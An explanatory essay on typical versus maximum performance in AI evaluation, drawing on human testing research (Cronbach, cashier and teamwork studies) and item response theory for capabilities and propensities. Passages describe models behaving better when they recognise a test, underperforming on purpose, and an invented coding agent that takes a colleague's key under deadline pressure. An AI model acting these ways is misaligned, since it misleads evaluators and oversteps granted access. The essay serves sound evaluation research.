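# Typical and maximum performance in AI evaluation: reporting alignment alongside capability

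## Typical behaviour, maximum performance and the question of one alignment rating

Companies that build AI models test them for skills, such as writing software and solving mathematics problems, and for conduct, including honesty, respect for rules and willingness to help with harmful requests. In April 2026, Anthropic called Claude Mythos Preview both its best-behaved model and its riskiest. These descriptions can both be true because behaviour ratings usually average results over many test situations, whereas the harm a model does depends on which situations arise in use, what the model can do in them and how closely people supervise it.

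### Cronbach's two kinds of test

Psychologists faced a version of this problem long before AI. Lee Cronbach's *Essentials of Psychological Testing* (1949) divided tests into tests of maximum performance and tests of typical performance, and later editions kept the division.

A school arithmetic exam is a test of maximum performance. The pupils know they are sitting an exam, they try as hard as they can, and each answer is right or wrong. Cronbach's example of typical performance was an employee's courtesy. Almost any applicant can be polite through a half-hour interview, but the employer needs to know whether she stays polite in her daily work. Klehe and Latham (2008), in *Predicting Typical and Maximum Performance with Measures of Motivation and Abilities*, quote Cronbach's summary that a test of typical performance investigates "not what the person can do but what he does".

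According to the Institute of Medicine's *Psychological Testing in the Service of Disability Determination* (2015), people taking ability tests are asked to solve problems as well as they can. On measures of personality, interests or values, they are asked to describe what they would commonly do, and the questions rarely have a correct answer. Later researchers extended the distinction from tests to job performance. Klehe and Anderson (2007), in *Working Hard and Working Smart*, treat typical and maximum performance as the ends of a continuum. A shift with the manager in the room is closer to the maximum end than an unwatched shift, but not as close as a ten-minute timed trial.

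Ability tests underrate people who do not try, and personality questionnaires overrate people who present themselves too favourably. Clinical psychologists therefore include separate short checks of effort and honesty in longer assessments. People who test AI models face both problems. A model may perform below its ability on a test of skill, and it may behave better than usual on a test of conduct because it recognises that it may be in a test. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness.

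### Capability, propensity and elicitation

Capability is what a model can achieve, and testers measure it by seeing how success changes as tasks get harder. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical account on which a machine-learning system has a capability exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". Pupils in an exam do the trying themselves, but with an AI model much of that job falls to the tester, who has to find the instructions, tools and settings that let the model do well. Testers call this work elicitation, which means using prompting, tools, training or repeated tries to bring out a capability or a behaviour.

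A failed attempt alone is weak evidence that a system lacks an ability. In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2025) distinguish competence, what a system could do under ideal conditions, from performance, what it does on a given occasion. They argue that researchers are too quick to read a language model's failure as a lack of competence. A student may fail to do a sum in her head but get it right with pen and paper. Similarly, a language model may miss a problem when it has to answer immediately but solve it when it can first write out intermediate steps. Other failures come from the form of the question, or from a side task, such as counting positions in an alphabet, that the model handles badly without a programming tool.

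The European Union's AI Code of Practice requires the companies that sign it to elicit their models' capabilities. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), signatories' methods must be at least state of the art, minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model, and match what a would-be misuser could get out of the model. A capability score is still a lower bound, since a better prompt or a longer run might have produced a higher one.

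Propensity is what a model tends to do, and testers measure it by observing how behaviour changes with incentives and circumstances. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) give examples such as social bias, risk aversion and sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the Code of Practice requires developers to consider sources of risk beyond capabilities, including propensities like a tendency to hallucinate, or state invented things as fact.

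*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) prefers the term "propensity" to "alignment" because it is more flexible and less loaded. A propensity is a tendency, such as an agent's appetite for risk, described without judging it. Whether that appetite is too large depends on what somebody wants from the agent. An alignment rating adds that judgement by summarising, in a single number, grade or label, how well a model's conduct matches what is intended. The phrase "our best-aligned model" is one example. To produce a rating, somebody has to choose the test situations and decide how much weight to give a lie relative to, say, a deleted file. Two careful teams could make different choices and rank the same models in a different order.

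Capability and propensity are easy to confuse in a test result. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues imagine a system that is highly capable of assigning staff to tasks but assigns them badly because it favours one gender or age group. The failure comes from a propensity, so more skill would not fix it. Mistaking a lack of skill for good behaviour is more dangerous. A model that never breaks into a server during testing may be well behaved, or it may not know how to break in. A capability test can help to distinguish the two. If the model lacked the skill, the next, more skilled version may start breaking in.

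### Why skill tests look for the best and conduct tests for the average

It makes sense to measure a model's maximum performance on skills, because solving harder problems is better than solving easy ones. One sound solution to a hard problem also shows that the model can solve it, however many times it failed before. Maximum performance matters for safety too, because a person who wants to misuse a model can reword a request a hundred times and may need only one useful answer.

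A single observation settles much less about conduct. One lie during testing shows that the model can lie, but not how often or in what circumstances, so testers run many scenarios and count. According to Romero-Alvarado and colleagues, most tests of this kind report an aggregate rate over a collection of prompts, and many reduce the behaviour to one summary score. They object that such a score depends on the mix of situations in the collection. If a tester adds easy cases, the score goes up although the model has not changed. Many of the tests also use hypothetical questions about what the model would do, with nothing at stake in the answer.

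*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) defines red-teaming as a structured exercise in which human testers or automated agents try to provoke harmful or rule-breaking behaviour. Red-teaming results describe the worst behaviour that determined testers could provoke, not what a typical user would encounter. In Cronbach's terms, this is close to a maximum for misconduct, with the testers making the maximum effort. Red-teaming can uncover a failure that an average would hide, but it doesn't show how often that failure would happen when nobody was trying to provoke it.

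### Two meanings of "under pressure"

The sentence "the model does well under pressure" can refer to pressure to perform or pressure to misbehave. A model is under pressure to perform when a task calls for its best possible effort, as an exam does. It is under pressure to misbehave when conditions such as a deadline or a blocked safe route make breaking a rule useful.

A student taking a supervised exam is under pressure to perform, and her mark is a fair guide to her ability. If the invigilator leaves while the answer sheet lies open on the front desk, and a scholarship depends on the result, she still has good reason to work hard, but she also has a reason to cheat. Her mark is no longer a good guide to her ability, but whether she uses the answer sheet shows how she behaves when she could gain by cheating, which an ordinary exam would not have shown.

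A deadline can both test skill and create pressure to misbehave, which is one reason people confuse the two kinds of pressure. A tight time limit on a well-guarded task tests an AI model's skill, but it also tests the model's conduct if a forbidden shortcut is available. Pressure to misbehave also differs from a malicious request. Nobody asks a student in an exam to cheat, and a user who sets a model an honest task may not know that the easiest way to finish it breaks a rule.

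### Four quantities and one coding agent

These distinctions split the question "how good is this model?" into at least four. The example below and its figures are invented. A software company uses an AI coding agent to work on its own code, where the agent reads files, edits them and runs commands. The company's one firm rule is that the agent must never use a password or access key that nobody gave it.

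| Quantity | Conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best achievement | 100 hard tasks, good tools, ample time to reason, ten tries at each | Solves 80 |
| Usual achievement | The same 100 tasks, hurried instructions from busy engineers, one try at each | Solves 55 |
| Usual conduct | 10,000 ordinary working sessions | Keeps the rule in 9,990 |
| Conduct under pressure to misbehave | The 100 of those sessions in which the agent lacks a permission it needs, the deadline is near and a colleague's key sits in a readable file | Breaks the rule in 8 |

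The drop from 80 to 55 has no bearing on alignment, because clearer instructions might close the gap without changing how the agent treats other people's keys. Psychologists' term "typical performance" can cover both how much a worker gets done and how decently she behaves while doing it. For an AI agent these are separate measurements, and a model can be mediocre on one and excellent on the other.

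The two conduct figures come from the same sessions. The agent keeps the rule 99.9 per cent of the time overall, but breaks it in 8 per cent of the sessions where a violation is useful. Those sessions make up one per cent of the total and contain eight of the ten violations. An engineer who saw only the overall figure could not infer how often the agent breaks the rule when doing so is useful.

Suppose the developer then releases an improved version that breaks the rule half as often in every kind of session. On the old mix of work, it would commit about 5 violations in 10,000 sessions, and its rating would rise from 99.9 to 99.95. But the company is pleased with it and gives it harder jobs with less supervision, so 500 sessions in 10,000 now involve a missing permission, a deadline and a key within reach. It breaks the rule in 4 per cent of those sessions, which makes 20 violations, and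 the other 9,500 sessions add about one more. The improved version therefore breaks the rule roughly twice as often as its predecessor did, and if it is also more skilled, it can do more with each key it takes.

Whether the single figure was useful depends on what the company wanted to decide. If it is choosing between two agents for the work it already does, and one violation does about as much harm as another, an average over sessions like its own is close to what it needs. If one agent behaves better than the other in every kind of session, the mix of sessions doesn't matter, because any sensible average that uses the same mix for both will rank that agent higher. A single score on a fixed set of tests can also give a developer some evidence of whether the latest round of training helped.

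Deciding whether to give the agent access to the customer database requires different information. The company needs the 8 per cent figure, some idea of how often such sessions will arise once the agent has the new access, and an estimate of the damage a skilled agent could do with a stolen key. That damage depends on the agent's maximum performance, which is measured by capability tests and not included in an alignment rating. Whether a single alignment rating is informative enough to act on, and what else the person deciding needs to see, therefore depends on the particular decision.

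## Studies of people: what workers can do and what they usually do

If Cronbach's division also holds for work, someone who excels in a trial may be unremarkable on an ordinary day. Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli published the first empirical test of this idea in *Relations Between Measures of Typical and Maximum Job Performance* (1988). They studied supermarket cashiers, whose work is easy to count.

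### The cashier study

The cashiers came from 12 supermarket chains and formed two samples, of 635 and 735 people. One sample was new hires and the other was established staff. *Predicting Top Performance* (Xu, 2010), a thesis on the same distinction among sushi chefs, describes how the cashiers' performance was measured. For maximum performance, each cashier took a job-sample test, a short exercise in the work itself. For typical performance, the researchers used four weeks of daily results. Both measurements covered speed and accuracy. Speed was how quickly a cashier processed items, and accuracy in daily work was based on the number of entries she had to void.

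Test speed correlated with daily speed at 0.14 in one sample and 0.32 in the other. For accuracy, the correlations were 0.11 and 0.17. All four are low on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. If speeds follow a bell curve, a cashier who was faster in the test than 84 per cent of her colleagues would have an expected daily speed higher than that of only about 56 per cent of them at a correlation of 0.14, and about 63 per cent at 0.32. Poor measurement is unlikely to explain the low correlations, since Xu reports that the measures were highly reliable.

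According to Klehe and Anderson, supervisors' ratings in the cashier study followed the cashiers' maximum speed and accuracy more closely than their typical speed and accuracy. This is probably because cashiers work harder when the supervisor is present.

Sackett and his colleagues set three conditions for maximum performance: people know that someone is evaluating them, they accept an instruction to do their best, and the evaluation is short enough for them to stay focused throughout. Typical performance is the average over a long period in which people are not thinking about being evaluated and nobody has asked them for a special effort. In 2007 Sackett added that maximum performance is what a person can produce on demand. For example, he could make seven of ten basketball free throws when he concentrated, so making ten in a row once would be luck and not his maximum.

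Sackett, as quoted by Klehe and Latham, also said that a fair comparison of typical and maximum performance needs reliable measures of both, taken in the same way, at the same level of detail and at the same time. If a researcher compares a stopwatch time from a test with a manager's opinion of the past month, a low correlation may only reflect the difference in how performance was measured. Most field studies don't meet these conditions. Some measured maximum performance in an assessment centre, where the tasks differed from the daily job, and others used the best stretch of ordinary work as the maximum. Laboratory studies can match the measurements, but they can't follow anyone for months. Sackett called the research on the distinction "my biggest disappointment" because so few people had studied something so useful.

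### Why ability and motivation change places

DuBois, Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli (1993) proposed an explanation for the low correlations. Performance depends on ability and motivation, and motivation consists of choices about whether to work on the task, how hard to work and how long to continue. In a short, supervised test, nearly everyone makes the same choices because slacking in front of an evaluator could get them into trouble, so differences in performance mostly reflect ability. In everyday work, people's choices vary more, so motivation matters more.

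For example, suppose that a worker's performance is her ability plus her effort, that the two are unrelated, and that each has a variance of 1 across the workforce. Performance then correlates with ability and with effort at 1/√2, or about 0.71. Now suppose that a supervised test cuts the variance of effort to 0.25 and leaves ability unchanged. The correlation with ability rises to 1/√1.25, about 0.89, and the correlation with effort falls to 0.5/√1.25, about 0.45. If effort in the test is unrelated to effort on ordinary days, test performance and daily performance correlate at only about 0.63, even though ability counts fully in both.

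DuBois and her colleagues tested the idea on cashiers, using measures of numerical ability, perceptual ability and memory. Xu reports that ability correlated significantly with maximum but not typical performance. Klehe and Anderson describe the result more cautiously, as a slight advantage for ability in predicting maximum speed. Witt and Spitzmüller (2007), in *Person—Situation Predictors of Maximum and Typical Performance*, studied 96 programmers and 181 employees who handled cash in vaults, and also found that general mental ability was related to maximum but not typical performance.

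None of this showed that people put in more effort when someone watches them, so Klehe and Anderson recorded effort directly. They asked student volunteers to imagine working for a computer retailer and to look up competitors' prices on two real websites for an hour and a half. The task was deliberately dull. Students clicked through catalogue pages and told apart monitors whose names differed by one letter, on a computer that also offered games and the open internet. Eight people quit, and the results cover 138. After about 45 minutes the experimenter came back, watched for five minutes, told anyone who asked that this was just a check on how things were going, and left.

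| | Alone, before the visit | Watched for five minutes | Alone, after the visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of time spent on the task | 70% | 82% | 59% |
| Task-related clicks a minute | 9.5 | 10.6 | 7.9 |
| Correct prices a minute | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Correlation of performance with time on the task | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| Correlation of performance with clicks a minute | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.44 |
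| Correlation of performance with enjoyment of the task | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.39 |
| Correlation of performance with knowledge of the subject | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Correlation of performance with efficient searching | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The students worked harder and found more prices while the experimenter was in the room. As DuBois and her colleagues had predicted, performance during the visit correlated less with motivation and more with ability. But one measure of motivation, the share of time students spent on the task, remained one of the best predictors of their performance even during the visit, so a test under maximum conditions is not a pure measure of ability.

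The theory also predicts that differences in effort shrink under observation. Average effort rose during the visit, but the standard deviation of time on the task was 24 percentage points both before and during it. The true spread may still have narrowed, because five minutes of behaviour give a noisier measurement than 45. Observation can also make people try harder without bringing out their best performance. Students searched slightly less efficiently during the visit than after it, perhaps because the visitor distracted them or made them nervous. In a separate experiment by Klehe, Anderson and Hoefnagels (2007), participants who had little confidence in their ability did worse under maximum conditions than under typical ones.

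In 2012, Beus and Whitman pooled earlier studies and estimated the overall correlation between typical and maximum performance at 0.42. The correlation varied with the complexity of the task, the type of performance measure and the setting of the study. Ability was again more closely related to maximum than to typical performance, and so was the personality trait of openness to experience. The timing features they examined made no meaningful difference, which fits poorly with a theory that makes short duration one of its three conditions for maximum performance.

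The pooled correlation of 0.42 is well above the cashier figures but below some laboratory results. In the price search, for example, performance during the visit correlated at 0.65 with performance before it and at 0.49 with performance after it. The pooled figure is best read as a moderate relationship that varies by kind of work, so it would be a mistake to apply it to a particular job.

A meta-analysis by Van Iddekinge and colleagues (2018), *Performance = f(Ability × Motivation)?*, found that ability mattered more relative to motivation in training and laboratory tasks than on the job, where the two mattered about equally. The separate effects of ability and motivation accounted for about 91 per cent of the explained variance in job performance. Their interaction accounted for about 9 per cent, although a textbook formula multiplies the two, which implies that ability counts for more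 in people who try hard. These results fit the arithmetic above, in which ability becomes a better predictor only because effort varies less.

These correlations compare people with one another. They don't show how far a person falls below their own best, which employers often want to know. Xu observed 48 sushi chefs at work in Canada and found a significant gap between their typical and maximum performance. The size of the gap was related to the chefs' self-regulation, tendency towards negative moods and time in the job. Conscientiousness and emotional stability, which Xu had expected to matter, did not predict it.

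Employers usually measure applicants' maximum performance when hiring, but the job depends on typical performance. Applicants know they are being assessed and need to concentrate only briefly, whereas employees are judged on months of work, much of it unobserved. Cascio and Aguinis (2001), in *The Federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978)*, suggest that this mismatch partly explains why psychologists find it hard to develop selection methods that account for more than a quarter of the differences in job performance.

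### When the test is of conduct

Klehe and Latham studied how well 167 business students at a Canadian university behaved as members of a team. This is closer to conduct than scanning groceries and looking up prices, which depend mainly on skill. Classmates anonymously rated each student on 13 behaviours, such as coordinating upcoming work with the people it affected, from 0 (almost never) to 4 (almost always).

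The ratings of typical performance came from each student's study group and covered a four-month term, when the students did not know they would be rating one another. The ratings of maximum performance came from a five-day project that counted for a quarter of a course grade. The instructor told the students that part of that grade depended on their classmates' ratings and urged them to do their best. The researchers had students rate the same behaviours on the same scale both times, and arranged the groups so that raters in the project would not simply repeat their opinions from the study group.

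The average behaviour rating rose from 3.20 for the term to 3.37 for the project, or by about a third of a standard deviation. The rise was modest, but so was the difference between the conditions. On a similar scale from 0 to 4, the students rated their awareness of evaluation, effort and focus at 2.90 during the term and 3.16 during the project. The behaviour ratings for the term and the project correlated at only 0.34, so the best team members in the assessed week were often not the best over the term.

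The predictors of good behaviour also changed. Early in the programme, the students had taken tests of teamwork knowledge and practical judgement, and some had given interviews about past decisions and future intentions. The researchers treated the tests as measures of ability and the interviews as measures of motivation. Both ability and motivation predicted behaviour over the term, with standardised weights of 0.29 and 0.33. During the project only ability did, with a weight of 0.65. Nearly everyone was willing to behave like a good colleague for a week with a grade at stake, so the openly assessed project largely measured whether students knew how.

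The same thing can happen more easily when people only describe their conduct. Employers use integrity tests to predict whether applicants will steal from the company or break its rules. An applicant can't write down an arithmetic answer she doesn't know, but on an honesty questionnaire she only has to recognise the answer the employer wants and tick it, which psychologists call faking. Her score reflects her usual behaviour, her grasp of what the employer values and her willingness to distort the truth.

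Exaggeration that differs from person to person is a bigger worry than a higher average score among applicants, because faking would do little harm to a ranking if everyone exaggerated by the same amount. Suppose one applicant deserves 7 out of 10 for honesty and answers candidly, while another deserves 5 and gives herself 9. An employer who hires on the score picks the less honest one because of her dishonesty, the trait the test was meant to screen out.

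One defence is to make the desirable answer hard to spot. In Klehe and Latham's interviews, questions about future intentions posed a dilemma with no obviously correct answer, so that interviewees would have to reveal what they meant to do. Answers to these questions correlated at 0.41 with behaviour over the term and at 0.25 with behaviour during the project, while answers about past decisions correlated at 0.34 and 0.11. The interviews therefore picked up something about ordinary conduct that largely did not show during the assessed week. However, the school had already admitted the students, so their places did not depend on their answers. Job applicants have more reason to guess what the interviewer wants to hear. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues recommend similar scenario-based tests for many tendencies of AI models, and the same caution applies to those tests.

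Another defence is to ask people who see the worker when she isn't trying to impress anyone. Colleagues are better placed than supervisors for this. In the price search, five minutes in the experimenter's company was enough to raise effort, even though the experimenter had no power over anyone's career.

### What carries over to AI models

Sackett's three conditions offer a way to check how much of this applies to AI.

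A cashier knows she is taking a job-sample test because someone has told her. Testers can tell a model the same thing or try to conceal it, but the model may also recognise a test from details of the prompt, and its evaluation awareness need not appear in anything it writes. In people, awareness and effort usually rise together, which is why psychologists can use an observer to produce maximum performance. That link need not hold in a model. Recognising a test might improve its conduct without changing its skill, and a model might even underperform deliberately. A cashier also has four weeks to forget about the evaluation and return to her habits. Many model sessions begin without any memory of earlier ones, so the model has no similar period to settle in.

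Effort is harder to translate from people to models. Klehe and Anderson had to infer it from clicks and time on the task. With a model, a tester can count how much text it generates while reasoning and how many actions it takes before it stops, and developers often offer a setting that controls how much reasoning it does. These are reasonable counterparts to how hard a person works and how long she keeps going. But a model's effort depends heavily on its settings and instructions, whereas a worker largely chooses her own, so a drop in a model's effort between test and use may have nothing to do with motivation.

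Comparisons of human and machine skill can mislead when the two are tested under different conditions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that people in experiments may receive instructions, practice trials and attention checks, while researchers test models without any worked examples. In those studies, the people are much closer to maximum conditions than the models are.

Short duration matters for people because attention fades. In the price search, clicks fell from 9.5 a minute in the first period to 7.9 in the last. A model does not tire from one session to the next, and more time often improves its best result because it can reason for longer and check its work. The maximum conditions for a model's skill may therefore be long sessions. However, each further step also gives the model another chance to break a rule.

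The correlations in this research describe how hundreds of different people rank in two conditions. A company deciding whether to use a particular AI model faces a situation with no human counterpart, because the model is, in effect, one person working in thousands of places at once. The pooled correlation of 0.42 cannot be used to predict how that model's behaviour will change between a test and ordinary use. Changes within the same people are more relevant, such as the rise from 0.65 to 0.87 correct prices a minute when the experimenter walked in.

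A test of one copy of a model is evidence about every copy that runs with the same settings and instructions, whereas watching one cashier tells a manager little about the next. A model's bad habits also have wider consequences than a cashier's, because they are present wherever people use the model.

Testers can also run a model many times from the same starting point, which is impossible with a person, who remembers earlier attempts and gets bored. This makes Sackett's requirements for a fair comparison easier to meet than in a supermarket, because a tester can keep the version, the task and the scoring the same and change only one thing, such as a sentence announcing an evaluation. But repetition complicates the idea of a maximum. The best of a hundred attempts may be luck, like ten free throws in a row, which Sackett would not count as something the player can produce on demand. Whether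 a lucky success should count for a model depends on whether the user can tell which attempt succeeded.

The largest difference is that a model has no stable set of tasks. Four weeks at the till are a fair sample of a cashier's job because the next four weeks will be much the same. Even in steady manual work, this is only roughly true. Cascio and Aguinis describe a study of sewing machine operators in which performance in two months was less correlated the further apart the months were. A model may answer homework questions in one product and edit a bank's software in another, and its developer may replace it within months. Anyone who reports a figure for its typical conduct therefore needs to state which users, tasks and period the figure covers.

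## Measurement theory: modelling capabilities and tendencies separately

A measure of an AI model's typical behaviour goes out of date when the model's users or tasks change, even if the model stays the same. *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* (Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues, 2026) argues that testers should instead measure how behaviour changes with circumstances. That relationship is a property of the model, and testers who knew it could predict how the model would behave on a new mix of tasks.

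### Capabilities and propensities as dispositions

A wine glass is fragile even when nothing is touching it, because it would break if struck hard enough. Philosophers call such a property a disposition. An engineer can measure fragility by striking identical glasses with increasing force and recording how often they break. She needs to know which feature of the situation affects whether a glass breaks, but not why it does.

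Voudouris and colleagues apply the same reasoning to AI. They want to measure p(v | π, θ), the probability of a behaviour v given the context π and the system's properties θ. A tester holds the system fixed, varies the context and maps how the probability changes. She varies the task's demands to measure a capability and the incentives to measure a propensity.

Voudouris and colleagues use arithmetic as their example of a capability. The tester varies the number of steps in a sum, the length of the numbers and the amount of carrying, and the result is a curve or surface instead of one score. A useful summary would be the largest number of steps at which the model still nearly always succeeds. For a propensity, the tester varies how much moral justification the user gives for a request, how urgent the need seems and whether anyone appears to be monitoring. Voudouris and colleagues present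 this as a test of honesty, but the behaviour they propose to count is giving disallowed advice, so the propensity is harder to define than arithmetic ability.

In the coding-agent example from the first section, the overall violation rate depends on the agent's violation rates with and without pressure to misbehave, and on the share of sessions under pressure, which reflects the company's work rather than the agent.

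### The case against averages and worst cases

Voudouris and colleagues compare using a benchmark, a fixed collection of test questions, to measuring the temperature of tea without a thermometer. Someone dips eight crude indicators into the tea, including a piece of chocolate and a hand. Five react, so the temperature is recorded as 62.5 per cent. Hotter tea would tend to score higher, but a different set of indicators would give a different number, and the procedure doesn't show how to extend the scale to molten iron. In their view, a score of 62.5 per cent on a collection of mathematics problems has the same defects. They cite a review of 445 language-model benchmarks in which nearly half were meant to measure something whose definition was contested or missing, and fewer than one in six used any statistical test to support comparisons.

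A benchmark score may also describe the wrong thing. A fragile glass in a padded box is still fragile, even if it survives a fall. Similarly, a harmless answer may come from the model, its instructions or a filter the company has placed around it. Testers have to say which of these they are measuring.

Red-teaming finds failures but does not show how common they are, because testers search only a small set of situations where they expect trouble. Some tests are also too dangerous to run, such as asking a model to attack a power grid to see whether it would. Voudouris and colleagues suggest extrapolating from safe tests, as engineers estimate a material's strength without loading it until it fails catastrophically. They acknowledge that the main scientific difficulty is finding features that harmless and dangerous tasks share.

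These objections are strong against treating an average or a worst case as a property of the model, but weaker against using either to make a decision, such as choosing between two agents for familiar work or delaying a release after a single red-teaming success. The alternative depends on knowing which features of a situation matter, and Voudouris and colleagues concede that there is no mature theory for identifying them. A tester who varied only urgency and oversight would miss a model that breaks rules when the safe route is blocked. Blocking that route changes both kinds of feature at once, because it makes the permitted method harder and the forbidden one more useful.

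### Item response theory

Psychologists already have curves of this kind for exams. Item response theory describes the chance that a particular test-taker will get a particular question, or item, right. Its most common form in AI evaluation is the two-parameter logistic curve:

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is a single number for the test-taker's ability, b is the item's difficulty on the same scale, and a is the item's discrimination. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability.

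If an item has a difficulty of 1, a test-taker whose ability is also 1 has an even chance of success, because σ(0) = 0.5. If the discrimination a is 1, someone with an ability of 2 succeeds with probability 0.73, and someone with an ability of 0 with probability 0.27. If a is 3, those probabilities become 0.95 and 0.05. An item with high discrimination therefore separates people just above its difficulty from people just below it.

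Statisticians usually estimate all these numbers together from a table showing who passed which item. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, did this for 192 language models and eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 prompts. They counted a response as correct if it earned credit on the benchmark, which for a harmful request usually meant a refusal. Discrimination varied roughly tenfold within every benchmark, so some prompts were far more informative than others. For several benchmarks, about ten prompts, each chosen based on the model's earlier answers, were enough to closely estimate the full score.

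The curves can also reveal suspicious patterns of answers. A student who fails the easy questions and passes the hard ones may be cheating or careless, even if her total looks normal. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues instructed models to be extremely cautious on only some of the test prompts, to imitate a model that selectively changes its behaviour when tested. Their check for improbable patterns caught at least 80 per cent of these cases, at a threshold that would also flag 10 per cent of ordinary models.

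Voudouris and colleagues object that curves estimated this way explain nothing. A high difficulty means only that many systems failed the item. Two items can have the same difficulty for unrelated reasons, and the number doesn't show how to write a third. The estimates also depend on which systems took part. Adding 1 to every ability and every difficulty leaves every success probability unchanged, so statisticians have to anchor the scale to the group they tested. If the curve fitted perfectly, a new group would only shift or stretch the scale. But AI evaluations involve few models, many of them closely related.

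Fonseca Rivera and colleagues ran into this problem. They split their models into two halves and used one half to pick the 25 most discriminating prompts in AdvBench, a set of harmful requests. In the other half, those prompts kept only 28 per cent of their estimated discrimination. A statistical correction for small samples raised the figure to 68 per cent. Voudouris is a senior author of both this study and the critique. The two positions are compatible because a fitted curve can shorten a benchmark and help to audit it without explaining what makes a model refuse.

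One remedy is to set the difficulty of an item before any system attempts it. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) wrote 18 rubrics for demands such as logical reasoning and knowledge of the natural sciences, with levels from 0 to 5 and above. They used a language model to apply the rubrics to 16,108 questions. They then estimated a system's ability on each scale from how its success rate fell as that demand rose, so the estimate does not depend on how other systems perform. If a question needs level 4 on a scale where the system reaches level 2, a tester can predict that the system will fail and explain why.

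### A curve with two sides

Being better at arithmetic never makes a sum harder, but too much or too little of a tendency can lead to worse results. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between $10 for certain, a 50 per cent chance of $30 and a 1 per cent chance of $500. The average payoffs are $10, $15 and $5, so the second option is best. A reckless agent takes the 1 per cent chance, and an overcautious one takes the certain $10.

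They therefore give each item a lower limit b_l and an upper limit b_u, and success requires a propensity θ between them. The formula multiplies a rising curve by a falling one:

P(success) = A × σ(a′(θ − b_l)) × σ(a′(b_u − θ))

Without the corrections A and a′, the product would be too low for narrow bands. With a slope of 1 and a band one unit wide, even a perfectly placed agent would succeed only 39 per cent of the time. Another of their examples shows why this would be wrong. An agent must choose between a red pot containing $100 and a blue pot containing $101. Even a slight preference for red leads to the wrong choice. If the blue pot contains $200, an agent can have a fairly strong preference for red and still choose correctly. The first item has a narrower band, but an agent that prefers blue should get both right every time.

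The corrections depend on r, half the width of the band:

a′ = a + e^(1/r) − 1

A = 1/σ(a′r)²

The adjusted slope a′ makes the curves steeper when the band is narrow, and the factor A sets the peak to exactly 1. In the $10, $30 and $500 example, θ is risk aversion, negative values mean risk seeking, and the limits are −3 and 1. With a = 1 and r = 2, a′ is e^0.5, or about 1.65, and A is about 1.075. At the upper limit, θ = 1, the rising curve is almost 1 and the falling curve is 0.5, so the probability of success is about 0.54. At θ = 2, the falling curve is about 0.16, and the probability of success drops to about 0.17.

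| Risk aversion (θ) | −4 | −3 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the best choice | 0.17 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.04 |

The limits mean roughly what difficulty means in an ordinary item response curve, the point at which success is as likely as failure. With a = 1, the probability of success at a limit is always between 0.5 and 0.57. On this scale, an agent at 0 has no systematic preference for risk or certainty, so it should pick the option with the best average payoff every time. But the formula gives it only a 0.90 probability of doing so, because the symmetric curve peaks at the middle of the band rather than at zero.

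The ordinary capability curve is the special case in which no amount of the trait is too much, so b_u goes to infinity. The band then becomes infinitely wide, 1/r goes to 0, a′ returns to a, and both A and the falling curve go to 1. This leaves σ(a(θ − b_l)), the two-parameter curve with the lower limit as its difficulty. Testers can therefore use one family of curves for both kinds of measurement while estimating a model's capabilities and propensities separately.

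Romero-Alvarado and colleagues also show why each item needs two limits and not just a midpoint. If a propensity is irrelevant to a task, the band stretches from minus infinity to plus infinity. If the task requires perfect neutrality, the band shrinks to the single point 0. Both bands have their midpoint at 0, so the midpoint alone can't distinguish these opposite cases.

### What the experiment found

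The experiment covered four propensities: preferring red to blue, risk aversion, introversion, and ultracrepidarianism, the habit of giving opinions on things one doesn't know about. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues prepared 1,412 multiple-choice questions that were easy enough for wrong answers to reflect a tendency more than a lack of skill. GPT-4.1 used a rubric for each propensity to mark each question's band. The researchers then estimated each model's propensity as the value of θ that made its pattern of right and wrong answers most probable.

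They tested ten open models from six families, along with OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1. All twelve are well behind the best models of late 2026. To shift a propensity, they gave each model seven instructions, ranging from an absolute preference for one extreme, through neutrality, to an absolute preference for the other. For strong risk aversion, for example, they told the model to take the safer option unless the stakes were high, such as when the risky one was worth more than twice as much on average. They also tested each model with no instruction.

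The measured propensity usually followed the instruction, with a correlation of at least 0.9 in 37 of the 48 combinations of model and propensity. Introversion was the exception, with only four of the twelve models reaching that level, and one of Nvidia's Nemotron models barely responded, with a correlation of 0.12.

The estimates of the models' default tendencies are less convincing. Llama 3.2 scored −2.79 on risk without an instruction, which is extreme risk-seeking, but +1.33, on the cautious side, when told to have no preference. GPT-4o and o1 both had a default of −1.34 with a standard error of only 0.02, but the fitted curve explained none of the variation in their answers, so the small error overstates the precision of these estimates.

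The researchers next asked whether propensities help predict which questions a model will get right. They trained classifiers on the 18 demand levels from Zhou and colleagues' rubrics, with and without propensity information. They scored each classifier by the chance that it would rank a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so guessing scores 0.5. On 360 questions, half of them unanswerable from the text supplied, the average score was about 0.68 with demand levels alone. Adding the band for ultracrepidarianism raised the average by just under 0.02.

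Romero-Alvarado and colleagues repeated the comparison on six existing benchmarks not designed to test propensities, including questions from law-school and civil-service exams. The classifiers gained almost nothing (0.0015) when they had already seen other questions from the same benchmarks. When a whole benchmark was held out, the average gain was 0.019, with improvements for 10 of the 12 models. The result is statistically significant but small. The researchers expect propensities to matter more in long tasks and social situations, neither of which they tested.

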